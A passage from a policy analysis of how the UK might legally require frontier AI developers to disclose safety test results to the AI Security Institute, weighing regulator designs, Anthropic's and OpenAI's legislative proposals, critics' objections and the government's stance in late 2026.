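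The worst outcome would be for AISI to report a danger and the regulator to ignore it. Afterwards, the regulator could blame AISI for an unclear warning, and AISI could blame the regulator for a slow response. An Act could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to answer a serious warning in writing within five days and to send the answer to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.

### A duty on developers, with AISI as the named recipient

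Parliament could instead write the duty into the Act itself. Every developer above a certain size would have to send AISI the results of its tests for listed dangers within, say, 14 days of finishing the tests, whether or not anybody asked. AISI could ask follow-up questions, which the company would have to answer. If a report was late or incomplete, AISI would certify this, and a minister would ask a court to impose the penalty. Once a regulator existed, it could take over from the minister.

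This is the quickest arrangement. A company that finished its tests on 1 March would have to report the results by 15 March, even if AISI did not know the model existed. The arrangement also needs no new organisation, so AISI would not lose staff to one, though it would have more reports to read.

Developers might also find it easier to accept, because AISI would read reports that every large company had to send rather than choosing whom to investigate. American officials would have less reason to complain that Britain was singling out particular American firms. Judges would decide penalties, which answers the Tony Blair Institute's worry that ministers might politicise enforcement. Ministers could still protect a favoured company by never going to court. The Tony Blair Institute's proposal that AISI should report publicly on who complies would make that embarrassing, and the Act could go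 further by letting AISI's director apply to the court if a minister did nothing for 30 days.

The weakness of a disclosure law is that a company could comply by reporting that its model was dangerous, and nobody would have a duty to respond. AISI should therefore have to warn ministers when a report shows a serious danger, and ministers should have to record what they decide. Ministers would still have no power to stop the model's release, which is why Byrne's committee wanted a regulator with stronger powers.

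Companies could also fulfil an automatic duty in form only. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 but kept a separate safety policy, and takes this as proof that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". The two documents may serve different purposes, but the risk exists. The Act could require companies to disclose the records their executives used in deciding to release a model. These are harder to distort, because the executives need them to be accurate.

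On balance, a duty on developers to disclose test results is the best first step. It would bring in evidence before the argument about a regulator is settled, and it would remain useful whichever body eventually enforced it. A new regulator becomes the better choice if Parliament also wants to control what companies do. Under any of these arrangements, AISI should receive the results directly but have no power to fine or block.

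### What developers say they want

The two companies AISI most depends on have both called for binding rules, though in America. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, published an essay that called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four Californian bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went into more detail on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation in the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The first would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Developers would publicly disclose serious incidents, and would share the most sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).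 British nuclear law makes the same distinction between disclosure and publication.

His other principles go beyond disclosure. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as hacking and loss of control, and the government could block a model's release or internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access". Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model from November to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

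Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". After this, his company would find it hard to argue that sending existing test results to a government is unreasonable in principle, though it could still argue that it should answer only to the American government. His timing also suggests a change to the British designs, because a duty that applies only when a company plans a release would miss the months in which its staff use the model internally. SCL reported that Byrne's committee likewise wanted safeguards to apply during development.

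Thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but reported that the companies were giving them less access than employees have, to protect trade secrets. If companies are limiting evaluators they invited, British officials should expect them to cite trade secrets too, and the Act should state which records a company may not withhold on those grounds.

### What critics of regulation say

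The most common objection is that large companies support regulation because it hurts their competitors. Malone News compares AI with American meat inspection. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. In 1906 they kept inspection taxpayer-funded, while smaller rivals became subject to the same rules. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's plan would likewise burden newcomers with costs that only rich companies can afford.

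This is a serious objection to licensing and continuous audits, but a weak one to a duty to send in existing results. That duty would take some staff time and apply only to developers that can already afford to train a frontier model. A start-up would be covered only once it could afford to do so, and the cost of the staff time would then be small compared with its computing bill.

The American Conservative also complains that the outside evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to the magazine. If these ties are a problem, they are an argument for sending the results to a publicly funded body such as AISI, which does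 not depend on the companies for income.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei devotes pages to making AI serve human purposes but none to making sure the officials who could switch it off do the same. He is right to worry about a single official who could shut down a company's models, but an official who can only read test results has much less power to abuse. Such an official could leak or ignore the results, and the criminal offences and reports to Parliament described earlier would limit both risks.

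Other critics want much more than disclosure. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Officials enforcing a ban would still need the power to obtain information, so that they could find out which models were approaching the forbidden level.

### The government's position from August to December 2026

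In August, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. He did not say what would count as failure. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* called his statement one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate. Within a month, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it, and the government announced no bill in response.

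*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that the government would not support Sobel's bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The following Monday, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain "needs access" to American and Chinese models and described bodies like AISI as the best guardrails (LBC, *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*). The human rights committee published its call for a new law the same day. Asked about AI risk, Downing Street pointed to the evidence that AISI gathers.

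Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reported that by the end of September Narayan was arguing that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that he told an audience at the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supplies and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a prohibition. Narayan's point would not help AISI even if it were correct,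 because the models it needs to know about come from California, and British copyright law does not require anyone there to disclose test results.

In October the government moved towards compulsory reporting of AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It made no similar announcement about test results.

Burnham then gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He read from a letter in which AISI told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI remained "highly uncertain" about this. AISI also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could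 cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported that he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Andy Burnham's main proposal was the Manchester Compact, an agreement he hopes the G20 countries will make when he hosts their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would rest on four principles, two of which bear directly on test results. Developers should tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The other two principles are that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, and that AI should do good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes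 UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham did not commit to legislation on disclosure. The Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to review whether the bill should cover government services. It did not promise a frontier AI bill, a new regulator or a power for AISI to obtain test results.

The compact could not replace such a law. An agreement between governments does not bind companies until each government makes it binding at home. The compact would also need the support of the United States, and Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act. According to SCL, Byrne's committee had already warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards in Britain. A British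 law would also help the negotiations, because Burnham could more easily ask other leaders to make developers disclose what they know if Britain already required it.

His first opportunity to change course is the government's reply to Byrne's proposal for a bill and a regulator. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so the reply is due by about 18 January 2027.
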